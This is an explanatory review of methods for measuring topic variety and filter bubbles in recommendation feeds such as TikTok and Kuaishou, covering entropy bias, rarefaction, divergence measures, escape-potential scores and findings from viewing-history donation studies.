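Any measure based on topics also depends on who chose the topics. Platforms design their labels for their own purposes and can change them. Hashtags come from creators, who may pick them to attract viewers. Researchers can group videos by their embeddings, but must decide how many groups to make. A language model can use titles or transcripts to sort videos into any list of topics, but changing the model or its instructions may move some videos to a different topic.

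Shang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform*, combined two of these approaches for 153,561 videos on the Chinese app Kuaishou. They grouped the videos' titles by computer, then labelled the groups by hand, which gave 37 broad categories, 281 middle ones and 382 narrow ones. A hockey match, for example, is labelled "sports", then "ball game", then "hockey". The videos' creators had used 79,705 different tags, so many that two videos of the same match could easily count as different topics.

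Changing how detailed the topic labels are can reverse a comparison between two viewers. Suppose one viewer sees 20 sports videos, two on each of ten sports. Another sees four videos on each of five broad topics, but those within each topic share a single narrow subject, such as football for sports or bread for cooking. The effective number of topics is 1 for the first viewer and 5 for the second with broad labels, but 10 and 5 with narrow labels.

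### The deep filter bubble

Sukiennik, Gao and Li (2024), in *Uncovering the Deep Filter Bubble*, looked for narrowing within a person's broad interests, which they call a "deep" filter bubble. For example, someone's sports videos might shrink from many sports to football, and then to one team. This narrowing would not show up under broad labels, because the person's mix of sport, music and cookery could stay the same.

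The paper uses a year of records from a Chinese short-video app, covering 400 million interactions, 20 million videos and 400,000 users who all registered on the first day of the year. Each video had a label at three levels, with 58, 326 and 512 categories. For each week and level, the paper divides the number of categories a user saw by the number that existed. The data exclude videos that users skipped immediately, so they are closer to a record of consumption than of exposure, the term the paper uses.

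Coverage of the broadest categories fell towards the end of the year, coverage of the middle ones grew, and coverage of the narrowest hardly changed. The researchers give the example of a new user who likes games, films and music. By the end of the year, the app mostly shows him games, but four or five kinds of them.

Feng and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as finding that the bubble gets stronger as categories get finer. This is probably because users saw a much smaller fraction of the finer categories, typically under 10%, against about 20% of the broadest. But some of that gap is automatic, because someone who never watches sport can't see any of the categories within it, as Sukiennik and colleagues themselves explain. The gap also depends on how much people watch. The data contain about 1,000 videos per user, or 19 a week if everyone watched steadily all year. If each were in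 a different category, 19 videos could cover a third of the 58 broad categories but under 4% of the 512 narrow ones.

The paper also reports the share of users "in" a bubble each week, using the same below-the-median test as *SimTok*. At most half of any group can be below its median, so this share can never exceed half, and it falls short of half mainly when many users tie at the median. Changes in the share are therefore weak evidence of whether anyone's feed narrowed, and the coverage figures are better evidence.

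Shang and colleagues applied the same median test to 10,000 volunteers over seven days. The share of people in a bubble stayed roughly stable among active users and rose steadily among those who watched fewer than three videos a day. But someone who watches two videos a day can see at most two categories, and will usually fall below the median however varied the feed is.

### Why short sessions look narrow

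Small samples make feeds look narrower than they are. A feed that picks each video at random from 30 equally likely topics has a true effective number of 30.

| Videos in the window | Topics seen, on average | Effective number, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 14 |
| 100 | 29 | 26 |
| 200 | 30 | 28 |

Coverage is low in short windows because rare topics haven't yet appeared. Entropy is also low, because chance makes some topics more common in the sample than in the feed and others less common, which looks like concentration. A day can therefore look narrower than a month even if the feed never changes.

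The generalist-specialist score also has this problem, since anyone who plays a single song gets the maximum score of 1. On Spotify, the people who listened least were slightly more likely to look like specialists.

The problem can also affect comparisons within a session. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) measures how much the entropy of a participant's viewing changes between the end of a warm-up and the end of a 15-minute exploration phase. If the later figure is calculated from more videos than the earlier one, some of the increase would occur even if the feed had not changed.

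One remedy is to estimate the error and add it back. According to a proof in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022), entropy calculated from a sample is too low by about (*K* − 1)/2*N* on average, where *K* is the number of categories and *N* the number of items. The Miller-Madow correction adds this amount. In the 20-video example, it raises the effective number from 14 to about 28, which is close to the true value, but this assumes the researcher knows the feed has 30 topics. *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* (2023) uses the number of observed categories in the correction instead. With the 15 topics that typically appear, the effective number would rise only to about 19.

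Corrections like this need a lot of data. A theorem about the Miller-Madow correction in *Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015) assumes at least 15 items per category, which means 450 videos for 30 topics. With far too little data, the correction can give impossible results. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) applied it to mutual information, a quantity related to entropy that can't be negative, and got values as low as −3.2 bits. Other corrections in the same test also failed, but their failures were harder to notice.

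The alternative is to compare samples of equal size. Ecologists call this rarefaction and have used it for over 50 years, because larger samples tend to contain more species. *Rarefaction is currently the best approach to control for uneven sequencing effort* (Schloss, 2024) describes the procedure. A researcher chooses a sample size and drops any sample smaller than that. They then draw that many items at random from each remaining sample, without replacement, and calculate the measure. They repeat this 100 or 1,000 times and average the results. To compare a viewer who watched 200 videos with one who watched 20, a researcher would repeatedly draw 20 of the 200.

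Schloss tested this on simulated microbial communities that differed in sample size but not in true diversity. Without rarefaction, the number of species rose strongly with sample size and entropy rose less strongly, while the measure based on squared shares wasn't sensitive to sample size. Rarefaction removed the link with sample size in every case. The result for squared shares may not carry over to feeds, because even his smallest samples had around 1,800 sequences. With 20 videos from the imaginary feed, the squared-shares version gives between 12 and 13 topics instead of 30.

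The app had logged over five recommended articles for every click, so to compare the two, Park repeatedly drew a sample of each reader's recommendations equal in number to the articles that reader had clicked on. This narrowed the gap in diversity, so part of the gap had come from the difference in numbers. But among the 251 readers with the fullest records, clicks were still more concentrated than recommendations, with an HHI 0.082 higher. Lee and colleagues also equalised the amount each reader consumed, and AI answers were still associated with a wider range of topics.

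In *Rarefaction, Alpha Diversity, and Statistics*, Willis (2019) argues against rarefaction because it can make equally diverse places look different. She would rather estimate how many species the sample missed, add them, and report the uncertainty. The same problem arises with feeds. Suppose a second feed also has 30 topics, but football fills 71% of it and each of the others fills 1%. In 20 videos, a viewer would see about six topics on this feed and about 15 on the even one. Willis is right that these counts are a poor guide to the number of topics each feed contains. But rarefaction correctly measures the difference in variety for someone who watches only 20 videos.

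## How is variety measured across weeks and months?

If Ana watches the same three topics every day and Ben's three topics keep changing, they can still have identical scores on any measure of a single day. To tell them apart, a researcher has to compare what each person watched in one period with what they watched in another.

### Counting new items

The simplest comparison counts how many items in a new list weren't in the last one. Lathia, Hailes and colleagues (2010), in *Temporal Diversity in Recommender Systems*, defined two versions. If a system recommends *N* items at a time, then

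turnover = (items that were not in the previous list) / *N*

novelty = (items that were not in any earlier list) / *N*

If nine of this week's ten films were also in last week's list, turnover is 0.1. If the tenth film was in a list two months ago, novelty is 0.

Lathia and colleagues tested these measures on Netflix film ratings, retraining three recommenders every week for 249 simulated weeks. A recommender based on films' average ratings changed at most one of its ten recommendations a week, on average. Two personalised methods changed more, but neither averaged more than about four of ten. Novelty was lower than turnover, because many of the films that entered a list had been in earlier ones.

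The researchers then alternated the two personalised methods from one visit to the next. Turnover rose to nearly 1, but over the whole period the system still recommended about 80 different films to the average user, the same number as the more varied method alone. A feed can therefore look fresh at every visit without becoming broader. In the extreme case, a feed that alternates between two fixed lists always has a turnover of 1, but its novelty is 0 from the third visit onwards.

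Turnover was also higher when users had been away for longer and when they had rated more films since their last list. Some of the effect of rating is probably automatic, because the recommenders never offered a film the user had already rated, so each rating could remove a film from the list.

### Turnover of topics

A feed that shows ten new football clips every day scores 1 on both measures, so counting topics is more useful for studying filter bubbles. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) sorted TikTok videos into 100 groups by computer, ranked each user's groups by watch time, and counted how many of the top *N* were new each day compared with the day before.

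| Size of the top list | New groups per day | Share that is new | Share if each day's list were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.96 | 79% | 95% |
| 10 | 7.22 | 72% | 90% |
| 20 | 12.30 | 62% | 80% |
| 50 | 18.04 | 36% | 50% |

The last column shows what turnover would be if each day's top list were a new random draw from the 100 groups. Even then, turnover would fall as the list got longer, because a longer list leaves fewer groups outside it. Turnover figures from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same *N* and a similar number of topics.

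Top-*N* turnover also exaggerates small changes. A topic that slips from 8% to 7.9% of someone's viewing may drop from fifth place to sixth, and a top-five measure counts this the same as if the topic had vanished. If many topics are about equally popular, the top five can change completely while the overall mix barely changes.

### Comparing the whole mix

Measures of divergence avoid this problem by using every topic's share. Wang and colleagues describe one common choice, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If topic *i* has a share *p*_i in one window and *q*_i in the next, then

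*D*(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *p*_i ln(*p*_i / *q*_i)

The KL divergence between two topic mixes is zero when they are identical. If a viewer's feed is half football and half cooking on Monday, and three quarters football and one quarter cooking on Tuesday, the divergence of Monday from Tuesday is 0.144. The divergence of Tuesday from Monday is 0.131, because the measure depends on direction. If Wednesday's feed is all football, the divergence of Tuesday from Wednesday is infinite, because Tuesday's feed included cooking and Wednesday's had none. Topics frequently drop out of a feed in short windows, so KL divergence often fails on real feeds.

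The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence fixes both problems by comparing each window with the average of the two, *M*:

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½*D*(*P*‖*M*) + ½*D*(*Q*‖*M*)

Researchers often use base-2 logarithms, which give a divergence between 0 and 1 bit. Here it is 0.05 bits between Monday and Tuesday and 0.14 bits between Tuesday and Wednesday.

*Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) explains what these numbers mean. Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose one of two days, then picks a random video from that day. The JS divergence is the average amount of information the video's topic gives about which day it came from. It is one bit if the days have no topics in common, because the topic then identifies the day, and zero if they have the same mix of topics.

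The divergence is a sum over topics, so we can see which topics caused a change. *Predictable Drifts in Collective Cultural Attention* (2025) uses this to calculate how much each book contributed to the difference between two months of library loans in Denmark. In our example, the loss of cooking accounts for 91% of the divergence between Tuesday and Wednesday.

Small samples inflate JS divergence. *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails* (2015) measures this bias by drawing two samples from the same distribution, where the true divergence is zero. For a feed with 30 equally common topics and 20 videos a day, the average divergence between two days would be 0.54 bits, more than half the maximum, even if its mix of topics never changed. With 200 videos a day, it would be about 0.05 bits. Researchers can reduce this bias with a bootstrap correction, drawing new samples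 from the observed data, measuring how far the estimate shifts, and subtracting the shift. They can also compare only windows with many videos.

### Splitting pooled variety in two

JS divergence also connects the variety of single days with the variety of half a year. Suppose we divide a viewer's history into *T* windows and give each the same weight. Let *p*_ti be the share of topic *i* in window *t*, and *m*_i its average share over all the windows. For any one window,

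−Σ_i *p*_ti ln *m*_i = −Σ_i *p*_ti ln *p*_ti + Σ_i *p*_ti ln(*p*_ti / *m*_i)

This holds because ln *m*_i equals ln *p*_ti − ln(*p*_ti / *m*_i). On the right-hand side is the window's own entropy, *H*_t, plus its KL divergence from the pooled mix. Now average both sides over all the windows. On the left, the average of *p*_ti is *m*_i, which gives the entropy of the pooled mix. So

pooled entropy = average *H*_t + average *D*(*P*_t‖*M*)

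The last term is the JS divergence for *T* windows, which is the same as the formula above when there are two windows. Pooled variety therefore has two parts, the variety within windows and the difference between them.

Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product:

effective number of topics overall = effective number within a window × effective number of distinct windows

This idea comes from ecology, where Lou Jost showed in 2007 how to split a region's diversity into two factors, the diversity of a typical site and the effective number of distinct sites. With *T* equally weighted windows, the second factor runs from 1, when every window has the same mix of topics, to *T*, when no two windows share a topic.

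If our three viewers divide their time evenly, Ana's half-year has 3 × 1 = 3 effective topics, Ben's has 3 × 20 = 60, and Cleo's has 60 × 1 = 60. Ben reaches the same total as Cleo because his few daily topics change over the half-year, while she sees all 60 every day.

The product is correct only if the researcher averages the entropies before taking the exponential. Suppose someone watches one topic on Saturday and nine others, equally, on Sunday. The pooled effective number is 6, because Saturday's topic takes up half the weekend's viewing. Averaging the entropies gives a within-day figure of 3, and 3 × 2 is 6. Averaging 1 and 9 directly gives 5, and 5 × 2 is 10, which is too high.

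Real days also differ in length, so adding up all the videos gives busy days more weight. The split still works if the averages use the same weights, but the largest possible number of distinct windows is then lower than *T*.

### Variety at every window length

A daily figure and a half-yearly figure are still not enough. Imagine three more viewers who each watch five topics a day, in equal amounts, from six sets of five topics. Dina moves to the next set every day and starts again after the sixth. Emil watches each set for 30 days. Farah alternates between two sets for 60 days, then between another two, then between the last two.

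| Window | Dina | Emil | Farah |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 days | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 6 days | 30 | 5 | 10 |
| 30 days | 30 | 5 | 10 |
| 60 days | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| 180 days | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Dina, Farah and Emil each see 5 topics a day and 30 over 180 days, so daily windows give the same 5 × 6 split for all three. But in a typical month Dina sees 30 topics, Farah 10 and Emil 5. Adding day-to-day turnover still doesn't distinguish Dina from Farah, because both replace all their topics every day.

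A plot of variety against window length would show the difference. A researcher cuts the history into windows of several lengths, such as 1, 2, 6, 30, 60 and 180 days. For each length, they average the entropies of the windows, convert the average into an effective number, and plot it. If every longer window consists of whole shorter ones, the curve can never fall, and each rise in entropy is the average JS divergence between the shorter windows inside a longer one. Dina's curve climbs within a week, while Emil's stays flat for a month. Ana's and Cleo's curves would both be flat, with Ana's low and Cleo's high.

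The topic count also depends on the day each window starts. Emil's 30-day windows contain 5 topics only because they begin on the days he changes sets. If the window slides forward one day at a time, most windows include parts of two sets, and his 30-day figure rises to about 8. Sliding windows are probably better when nobody knows in advance when a person's interests will change.

The shortest window could also be a session, which researchers can identify from logins or, as *Towards Multi-Aspect Diversification of News Recommendations Using Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) suggests, from gaps in a person's activity. A day that includes football at lunchtime and cooking in the evening will look broader than either session alone.

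The curve needs a correction for sample size because longer windows contain more videos, which would make even an unchanging feed seem to broaden. Finer topic labels increase this bias by adding categories. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) estimated entropy from samples of distributions with different numbers of categories, and the estimates fell further below the true values when there were more categories. Rarefaction, which randomly samples the same number of videos from every window, would make the curve for an unchanging feed flat.

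### How long a topic stays, and how soon it returns

The curve doesn't show which topics come and go. To track this, a researcher can set a threshold, such as a place in the day's top five, and record how many days in a row each topic stays above it (persistence) and how many days pass before the topic comes back (return time).

Dina's topics last one day and return after five days away. Emil's topics last 30 days and never return. Farah's topics alternate daily for two months and then disappear permanently. Quick returns fit a viewer who tires of a topic and then regains interest, while a topic that lasts a month and never returns looks more like a hobby that ended or a trend that passed. The timing alone isn't enough to tell whether the viewer or the algorithm caused these patterns.

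Some runs and absences will be incomplete. Emil's first five topics are missing for the last 150 days of his record, so we know only that their return time is at least 150 days. Leaving such topics out would make returns look faster than they are. Statisticians handle incomplete times with methods they developed for medical studies in which some patients are still alive at the end.

Chance also makes rare topics seem to come and go. If a viewer sees 20 videos a day, a topic that makes up a steady 2% of the feed will appear on only a third of days. It will seem to return constantly if a single appearance counts as a return. Requiring more appearances, or counting by week instead of by day, would reduce the problem.

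### Is the feed getting narrower?

Michiels and colleagues define a filter bubble as involving a fall in variety over time, so testing for one means tracking variety across several time windows. Researchers usually calculate entropy separately for each window and check whether it declines. Wang and colleagues suggest looking at the change in entropy from one window to the next alongside the KL divergence. They take entropy that keeps falling while divergence stays low as a sign that the feed is gradually reinforcing a narrower mix. The fall in entropy is essential because low divergence alone only shows that a feed is stable, and a very stable feed can also be very broad, as Cleo's is.

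Windows can contain a fixed number of videos instead of a fixed number of days, which keeps the sample size constant. *PersonaAct* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts the categories in sliding windows of 50 videos. But if the window slides by one video at a time, neighbouring windows share 49 of their 50 videos, so a long, smooth decline in the count may contain only a few independent observations.

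A researcher concerned about one topic can instead track its share of the feed. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) joins all of a test account's sessions into one sequence, because the number of videos varies from day to day. It then divides the sequence into bins and calculates the fraction of recommended videos in each bin that are on the account's assigned topic. This fraction is more sensitive than entropy to an increase in that topic's share, but it can't detect a loss of variety elsewhere in the feed.

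An average over many people can also mislead. If users with broad tastes stop using an app halfway through a study, average variety will fall even if no individual's does. Kiddle, Kroon and colleagues (2026), in *Do news access pathways moderate filter bubbles?*, tested for gradual narrowing in the browsing histories of 179 people in the Netherlands over about a year. Their model separates differences between people from changes within each person, so they could test both whether people who get more of their news from search see a wider range of it and whether the same person sees a wider range when she searches more than usual.

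The length of the window can also hide a trend. If a viewer watches five topics every day but rotates through twelve sets of topics in January and only two in June, her daily entropy stays flat while her monthly effective number of topics falls from about 60 to 10. A flat daily trend therefore can't rule out a filter bubble, and researchers should repeat the test with longer windows.

### How easily can a user leave?

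Even a fall in variety over time doesn't show whether a user is stuck, because she may be happy with a narrow feed that would widen as soon as she watched something else. Feng and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called "bubble escape potential" in December 2025, based on the idea that a bubble is severe if someone who tries to leave it still sees little variety.

They started with records of film ratings and book reviews, and used a language model to play 200 simulated users with tastes taken from real people's histories. In each of eight rounds, the users received recommendations and chose items, and the system retrained on their choices. The researchers ran this twice with the same users. In one run, the instructions told users to explore items outside their tastes. In the other, the instructions told them to rely on the recommendations. If *D*_ut is the number of categories recommended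 to explorer *u* in round *t*, and *D′*_ut is the number recommended to the passive version of the same user, then

escape potential in round *t* = Σ_u *D*_ut / Σ_u *D′*_ut

The final score is the average over all eight rounds. If explorers get 8 categories on average and passive users get 5, the score is 1.6. A lower score is supposed to mean a worse bubble. Feng and colleagues describe the score as a probability of escape, but it can't be a probability, since they expect it to be at least 1.

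The measure relies on simulated users behaving like real people, and their choices agreed with real users' preferences 68% of the time. It also relies on the assumption that any extra variety the explorers see comes from the system's response to them, but one of the paper's results casts doubt on this. A recommender that picks items at random ignores what users do, so explorers and passive users should get equally varied lists and the score should be 1, but it was 1.35. The likely reason is that the researchers also set the explorers' activity to the highest level and the passive users' to the lowest, so the explorers probably looked through more pages and saw more categories. If so, 1.35 is roughly the score of a system that doesn't respond to users at all. TiCoSeRec, one of the more accurate recommenders in the study, scored lower, at 1.24.

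A ratio also doesn't show how much variety there is. The score stays the same if variety grows by the same proportion for both groups, which Feng and colleagues consider an advantage. A feed that offers passive users 2 categories and explorers 3 therefore gets the same score as one that offers them 20 and 30. The score can even fall when both groups see more categories. If random items raise the passive users from 5 categories to 8, and the explorers from 8 to 10, the score drops from 1.6 to 1.25. This could explain why replacing 30% of the recommendations with random items slightly lowered the escape potential, which the researchers found counter-intuitive. They suggest that a little randomness may reinforce personalisation, but the random items may instead have increased variety by a larger proportion for passive users.

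Zhao and colleagues use the same name, escape potential, for a different quantity measured on real apps. They recorded two people's viewing and trained software to imitate how long each person watches a video. The software uses an account for 400 steps in the person's usual way, then for another 400 steps with the watch times reversed. If the person would have watched a video for longer than 90% of other videos, the software gives it a watch time from the bottom of that person's range in the second phase. The escape potential is the JS divergence, in bits, between the categories recommended in the two phases. A score of 0 means the mix didn't change, and 1 means it changed completely.

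This procedure assumes that the mix would have stayed the same if the watch times hadn't been reversed. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues let accounts keep their usual habits for 800 steps, but report only how varied those feeds were, not how much the mix changed between the first and second halves. Without that baseline, changes due to new trends, the feed's ordinary turnover or chance also count as escape. If an app had 100 equally common categories, two samples of 400 videos from an unchanging feed would score about 0.1, close to the paper's lowest score of 0.11. A feed that switched from only comedy to only music would get a perfect score, although the user would have moved from one bubble into another.

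Duplicate accounts provide a better comparison. Northeastern University (2026) describes how Kaplan and colleagues copied TikTok accounts with the same viewing history and split the copies into two groups. One group marked further videos as "not interested", while the other swiped past them. Trends and ordinary turnover affect both groups, so a lasting difference between their feeds is much more likely to come from the button. To measure how much either response reduces an unwanted topic, a researcher would also need a third group that kept watching as before. They could then plot the topic's share of each feed and count how many videos it takes to halve.

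### Which measure answers which question?

| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Turnover of items | How much of this list is different from the last one? |
| Novelty | How much of this list is appearing for the first time? |
| Turnover of the top *N* topics | Do the user's largest topics change from one window to the next? |
| KL or JS divergence | How far has the whole mix of topics moved? |
| Split of pooled entropy | Does long-run variety come from within windows or from differences between them? |
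| Variety by window length | How long does it take for a narrow feed to become broad? |
| Persistence and return time | How long does a topic last, and does it come back? |
| Trend in entropy | Is variety falling, at a given window length? |
| Escape potential (Feng and colleagues) | How many more categories do simulated explorers see than passive users? |
| Escape potential (Zhao and colleagues) | How different is the mix after an account's watch times are reversed? |
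| Duplicate accounts | What difference does one change in behaviour make to the feed? |

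## What do the viewing histories of real users show?

TikTok users' viewing records show that their watch time is concentrated on a few topics each day but spread much more broadly over half a year. In one group of 100 people, about half of each day's watch time went to five topics. Most of those topics changed by the next day, and over several months a typical person's top five took up only about a fifth of their watch time. Whether this is evidence against a filter bubble depends on how the researchers defined a topic and how much of the pattern came from the feed rather than the viewer.

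Researchers get viewing histories from users or from the platform. In a data donation, users ask the platform for their own records and pass them on to researchers. Platforms can also share their logs directly. These logs can cover hundreds of thousands of people from the day they join, but platforms usually share them only with researchers they have chosen to work with.

### A hundred TikTok histories

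Maleeha Masood and colleagues at the University of Illinois collected the 100 histories for *Counting How the Seconds Count*. They recruited people on a campus and through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and offered $15 for each donation. Of the donors, 60% were aged 18 to 24 and 67% were women. The histories included 3.9 million different videos, and the researchers could analyse 2.65 million of them.

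A TikTok history file gives the address of each video and the time it came up, but not how long the user watched. The researchers inferred the watch time from the gap before the next video. If one video started at 12:12:12 and the next at 12:12:24, they counted 12 seconds of watching. They discarded any video with an inferred watch time of more than three times its length, because the user had probably put the phone down.

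To sort the videos by content, the researchers ran each one through Video-LLaMA, an AI model that processes both pictures and sound. They compressed the model's internal representation of each video (its embedding) to 100 numbers. They then used a standard method called k-means to divide the videos into 100 clusters, placing each video in the cluster whose average it most resembled. They chose 100 clusters because adding more improved the fit only slightly. They could work out what the videos in 88 of the clusters had in common, such as being street interviews or make-up tutorials, but not those in the other 12.

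They then tested the clusters on 22 people. In each round, a participant watched two pairs of videos, one from a single cluster and one from different clusters, and said which pair was more alike. Participants picked the same-cluster pair 85% of the time, where guessing would have given 50%.

### Narrow days, broader months

On an average day, a donor's feed included videos from 52.5 of the 100 clusters. But about half of the donor's watch time went to five of them, and 80% went to twenty. About four of the top five clusters changed from one day to the next.

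For the longer period, the researchers cut the histories to 160 days (which they call six months, though it is closer to five) because about a fifth of donors had nothing earlier. The median donor's top five clusters took 21% of watch time, and the top 10, 20 and 50 took 33%, 52% and 83%. If all 100 clusters had equal shares, those figures would be 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. The longer record is broad but far from even. Some of that unevenness may not reflect personal taste, because some clusters are probably common in everyone's feed.

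The top-five share fell from about 50% for a day to 21% for the half-year. Only the size of that fall is informative, because the share can't rise with a longer window. Each day's own top five clusters take at least as much of that day's watch time as the half-year's top five do, so the average day, weighted by watch time, is at least as concentrated as the whole period.

If donors spread their watch time as evenly as these published shares permit, the effective number of topics would be roughly 28 for a day and 70 for the 160 days. Dividing the second number by the first gives about 2.5 effectively distinct days. Both topic numbers are upper limits for a hypothetical typical donor, so the true ratio could be quite different. Still, the donors seem less like Ben, whose three daily topics keep changing, than the turnover of their top five topics implies. Each day had a few heavily watched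 topics and many lightly watched ones, and the lightly watched topics probably overlapped a great deal between days. The turnover also needs to be compared with chance, since a day's top topics would change somewhat even if the feed's mix of topics stayed fixed.

Masood and colleagues conclude that users may inhabit narrow "micro-bubbles" in a session while seeing diverse content over time, but they measured days, not sessions. Donors averaged 332 videos a day, while people in a separate part of the study averaged between 22 and 31 in a ten-minute session. Sessions must be at least as concentrated as days, for the same arithmetic reason that days are at least as concentrated as the half-year, but we can't work out the size of the difference from that. Someone who watches a mix of the same thirty topics at every sitting would have sessions not much narrower than her days.

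### Were the days getting narrower?

The share of time in a donor's top clusters hardly changed over the 160 days. However many top clusters are counted, the paper reports a slope of less than 0.0004 in either direction and treats it as zero. This is evidence, though not conclusive, against a steady narrowing of what these people watched each day. If the slope is the change in the share per day, as it seems to be, the share could still have drifted by about six percentage points over the period. Donors also spent more time on the app as the months went by. If that meant more videos a day, the later days should have looked slightly broader because they were larger samples, so a flat share could hide a little narrowing.

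The other difficulty is that the donors were already regular TikTok users. If a feed narrows sharply in its first month and then stays that narrow, a record that starts in the second year will show no change. The definition by Michiels and colleagues requires a fall in diversity, and the histories can rule out a large fall in daily variety during the record but not before it.

Masood and colleagues do report one change over time. The average number of likes on the videos that donors saw fell by 617 a day. The researchers think TikTok was learning each person's tastes and replacing popular videos with niche ones. That is possible, but videos from early in the record had had longer to collect likes by the time anyone looked up the counts. Even if the researchers are right, a more niche feed isn't necessarily narrower, because a person could move from popular videos on forty subjects to obscure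 videos on the same forty.

### What counts as a topic?

Many of the 100 clusters listed in the appendix describe a format, such as podcast clips, people holding a microphone and interviewing others, women sitting in cars and talking, and split-screen videos with unrelated content. A podcast clip can be about tax, football or divorce, so someone who watched only podcasts might look very narrow while hearing about dozens of subjects. A football fan's single interest could also look like four, because matches, interviews, podcasts and reaction videos could fall into different clusters.

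Some clusters also overlap. One contains cats and dogs with their owners, another contains funny videos of cats and dogs with their owners, and a third contains cats and kittens. If a donor's favourite shifts from the first to the second overnight, the turnover measure counts a new topic, though the donor would probably say she was still watching pets. The clusters for interviews, Minecraft videos and relationship advice overlap in similar ways. Merging overlapping clusters would probably lower the turnover and raise the share of the top five.

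The test with 22 people doesn't show how serious this is. Two videos from different clusters will usually have little in common, such as a kitten and a basketball match, so it is easy to see that two kitten videos are more alike. A harder test would compare a pair from one cluster with a pair from two neighbouring clusters. The researchers also told participants to treat videos with similar audio or the same people as similar, so a high score doesn't show that the clusters correspond to subjects.

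Three more clusters consist of adverts. They count towards the 52.5 clusters in a day's feed, but companies pay to show adverts, so these clusters aren't evidence that the recommender is exploring a user's interests.

Viewpoint is even harder to tell from the clusters, because a cluster of people talking into microphones would look the same whichever party they supported. But in a German study of real users' TikTok feeds, reported by the Stuttgarter Zeitung, politicians and parties mostly reached people who already agreed with them.

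Finally, about 30% of the videos in a typical history are missing from the analysis, for example because someone had deleted them or made them private. TikTok removes some kinds of video more than others, and some creators delete more of their work, so the analysis could underrepresent whole subjects.

### Was it the feed or the viewer?

In the study, the feed offers videos from 52.5 clusters, but five clusters take up half the viewing time. These figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't by itself show that TikTok offers a broad choice and people narrow it for themselves. A cluster counts towards the 52.5 even if its only video is one that the donor swipes past in a second, but that video barely affects the top-five share, which is based on viewing time.

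To compare exposure with consumption, we would need the same measure for both, such as the share of videos shown that came from the five most-shown clusters, but the paper doesn't give this figure. If it were also about 50%, the feed would be as concentrated as the viewing, whereas if it were 20%, most of the concentration would come from what people chose to keep watching.

In a study of donated TikTok viewing histories, people watched about half of all videos for less than a tenth of their length. Watch time therefore depends heavily on which videos people reject. Yet the paper concludes that "the system exploits heavily each day", which attributes the concentration in watch time to TikTok.

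The study's analysis of likes gives a little more information about the feed itself. The researchers measured how different each liked video was from the videos just before and after it. On their scale, two gaming videos were 28 points apart, and a gaming video and a concert video were about twice that. The ten videos after a like were on average 4.6 points further from the liked video than the ten before it. When they compared the 100 videos on either side, the difference was only 0.35 points.

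So the next few videos after a like were not more similar to the liked one, although many users expect them to be. Masood and colleagues suggest that a run of similar videos may encourage people to like one, or that TikTok may explore more after a like. A simpler possibility is that similar videos come in runs and people tend to like one towards the end of a run, in which case the following videos would be less similar even if TikTok ignored likes. None of this rules out a slower effect, in which one day's likes change the next day's feed.

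### More donors, but no topics

An earlier and larger collection of TikTok histories provides much less evidence about variety. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues, 2024) covers 9.2 million views by 347 people between July 2020 and February 2022. The researchers recruited donors with Facebook adverts aimed at Americans, but 52% of the donors lived in Africa.

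The average donor watched 107 videos on the first day of the record and consistently more than 200 a day after 80 active days. Yet the share of videos that people watched to the end stayed at about 45%. We might expect that share to rise if TikTok had been getting steadily better at matching videos to each person. But the researchers suggest that people may also become choosier as they see more videos, or that TikTok may deliberately include some that it expects them to skip. The data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

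These donors also abandoned videos early less often than Masood's did, leaving only 24% before the one-fifth mark. The two groups came from different countries and years, which may explain the difference. The difference also suggests that weighting topics by watch time could change the results much more for some groups than for others.

The share of views that came from accounts the donor followed stayed flat, at about 10%, even as the average number of followed accounts grew from 40 to 350. So following more accounts didn't narrow these feeds to familiar creators. The study didn't classify videos by topic, though, so a feed drawn from thousands of accounts the donor didn't follow could still have covered a single topic, such as football.

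Because viewing grew so much, topic counts from these records should be compared over equal numbers of videos. The study also includes only people who were still using TikTok and had at least three months of records. If narrow feeds bore people and drive them away, the remaining histories will look broader than the feeds TikTok produced for all its users.

### How much of a feed follows known interests?

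Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, reused the same donations to separate exploitation from exploration. They studied the first 1,000 videos in the records of the 220 people who had at least that many. That is about 11 days of viewing at the median of 90 videos a day that Zannettou and colleagues found, or three days for someone as active as Masood's donors.

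The researchers labelled a video as exploitation if it was connected to something earlier in the person's history, usually within the previous 50 videos. For example, if a woman liked a video about sourdough and another with a related hashtag appeared 30 videos later, the second counted as exploitation. A video also counted as exploitation if its creator had already appeared in the window, or if it shared a hashtag with a video she had watched to the end. All other videos counted as exploration. They removed generic hashtags such as #fyp and grouped similar hashtags together.

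By these rules, slightly over half of the videos counted as exploitation. But unrelated videos sometimes share a hashtag by chance, so the researchers also made artificial histories by swapping videos between users. In those, 20% of videos still counted as exploitation, as did 31% of the videos shown to five automated accounts that behaved at random. After allowing for chance matches, the researchers estimate that TikTok exploited known interests in 30% to 50% of the videos.

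The lower end, 30%, comes from subtracting 20 percentage points from 50%. This probably overcorrects, because accidental matches can add to the count only when a video that isn't exploitation is labelled as exploitation. If a fifth of the videos that weren't exploitation were mislabelled this way, an observed 50% would mean a true figure of 37.5%. The remaining videos weren't necessarily exploratory in the ordinary sense either, because TikTok can recommend a video that people with similar histories enjoyed, even if it shares no hashtag or creator with anything the user has seen.

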